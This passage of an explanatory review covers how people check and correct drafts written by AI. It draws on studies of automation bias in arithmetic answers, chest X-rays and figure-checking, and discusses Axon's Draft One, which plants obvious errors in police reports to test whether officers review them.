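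Linking a claim to its source helps an editor find evidence faster, but the editor may take the link itself as evidence. In *HoT* (2025), 63 students checked LLM answers to arithmetic and reading problems. Highlights linking the answers to facts in the questions made checking about 15 seconds faster, but also tended to make students believe an answer was right. The sources in the dermatology study carried a similar risk when the LLM was wrong.

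By contrast, participants in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) relied less on wrong answers when the accompanying explanations contained inconsistencies. The researchers suggest using software to highlight such contradictions. This could help an editor notice that a letter gives two different ages for the same patient, but not that it gives the same wrong age twice. As in the studies of confidence signals and the links in *HoT*, participants were judging answers, not editing documents.

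### Keeping a record and boxing the suspicious region

An editor may also accept an error because she doesn't want to disagree with the AI system on record. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), a different team from the one that compared ophthalmologists with ChatGPT, tested this with chest X-rays in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*. Six radiologists read the same 90 X-rays in four sessions at least a month apart, deciding each time whether the patient needed a follow-up scan. Half the patients had lung cancer.

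In the first session, the radiologists worked without AI. In the other three, they saw supposed AI results that the researchers had written, 12 of them deliberately wrong. The researchers told them before one of these sessions that the AI results wouldn't be kept, and before the other two that they would be. In one of those two, a box also marked the suspicious region on every X-ray the AI called abnormal. The researchers excluded one radiologist who hadn't fully believed the cover story. The table shows errors on the 12 X-rays with wrong AI results.

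| | Cancers missed | Healthy patients sent for follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI result kept, no box | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI result deleted, no box | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI result kept, box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

Deleting the AI result significantly reduced unnecessary follow-ups but not missed cancers, while the box significantly reduced missed cancers but not unnecessary follow-ups. Both effects were small in absolute numbers. The 5.5-point reduction in follow-ups is about two of the 40 decisions that five radiologists made on eight healthy patients. Even with the box, the radiologists missed far more of these cancers than they had without AI.

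The cancers the AI missed had no boxes, because it had wrongly called those X-rays normal. So boxes apparently helped radiologists even with X-rays that had none, contrary to the worry about unmarked text. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that boxes on other X-rays saved the radiologists effort that they could spend on the rest. But the session with boxes always came last, when the radiologists had already seen the X-rays three times.

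The experiment tested decisions and reported accuracy and confidence, not reading time. No patient or lawsuit depended on the record. In a hospital that keeps AI drafts, a doctor might defer to them more because a lawyer could later ask why she changed one, or less because she is responsible for the letter she signs.

### Corrections, checklists and bonuses

Reporting an error takes less work than correcting it. Beck and colleagues required half their participants to enter the correct figure whenever they marked one as wrong. These participants accepted more of the planted errors but rejected fewer correct figures. Their overall accuracy was 68 percent, compared with 66 percent for the others, but the difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for other characteristics. Editors always have to supply the correction, so experiments in which people only flag errors may overstate how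 many errors editors would remove.

Offering a bonus of £0.75 to the most accurate tenth of participants made no meaningful difference. The researchers note that the bonus may have been too small or seemed out of reach, or participants may already have been doing their best.

Participants often missed errors that broke rules shown on the screen. They caught 82 percent of figures with mistakes such as confused digits, and about 77 percent of figures taken from the wrong year or category. But they caught only 31 percent of the errors that required understanding the rules for a valid figure, although these rules were at the bottom of every page.

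A checklist may work better if it tells people what to look for. The question about citations seemed to do this for the scientists who checked an LLM's answers about their own papers. Longer instruction doesn't guarantee that people will catch more errors, since trained peer reviewers still missed most of the planted flaws.

### Writing something before opening the draft

An editor can write down her own answer before opening the draft, which should help most with catching omissions. For example, a doctor editing a draft about blood-pressure tablets could first write "dose, high potassium, call if she faints". If the draft doesn't mention fainting, the list will remind the doctor to add it.

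The evidence on answering before seeing the AI's output comes mainly from studies in which everyone answered first, so they can't show how much it helped. The oncologists still stayed close to GPT-4's drafts, and the dermatology physicians sometimes gave up a right answer for the LLM's wrong one or rejected its good advice.

Writing the whole letter first would use up the time that a draft is supposed to save. Writing a short list takes less time. If the list takes one minute and prevents one omission in every five letters, editors spend five minutes per omission prevented. No published experiment seems to have tested this by randomly assigning some editors to write a list or an outline before everyone corrected the same faulty draft.

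### Planting obvious errors in police reports

Draft One, software from the US body camera maker Axon, turns camera audio into draft police reports and plants errors in them. The ACLU (2024), a US civil liberties organisation, describes a setting that randomly adds silly sentences to the draft, such as one about a flying squirrel entering the scene. In *Reporting Live*, an interview on the police website Officer.com, Axon describes these sentences as obvious errors that the officer has to remove before submitting the report.

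The feature is optional, and Axon's *Draft One User Guide* explains that a department's administrators can configure the safeguards. The ACLU quotes Axon's chief executive conceding that police agencies gave the feature "not-great feedback." Draft One also leaves placeholders where the officer must add details. The City of Boulder, whose police use the software, acknowledges that the drafts can contain mistakes and relies on officers to review them and sign off.

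No published study seems to show that the silly sentences help officers find real errors. An officer can spot a flying squirrel while skimming, but she has to remember the incident or watch the recording to notice a threat attributed to the wrong man. People in the prevalence experiments learned to find common targets but still missed rare ones, so officers could learn to look only for nonsense.

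The check could still help by making officers read reports they would otherwise submit unread. Suppose that 20 percent of officers don't read their drafts and the others correct 40 percent of the real errors. Then 68 percent of the errors remain (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6). Even if the silly sentences made everyone read as carefully as the second group, 60 percent would still remain.

A department could test this by randomly turning the feature on for some officers and comparing their finished reports with the recordings. It would also need the original drafts to measure how many errors officers corrected. EFF, a digital rights organisation, objects that Draft One keeps no record of which parts of a report the AI wrote.
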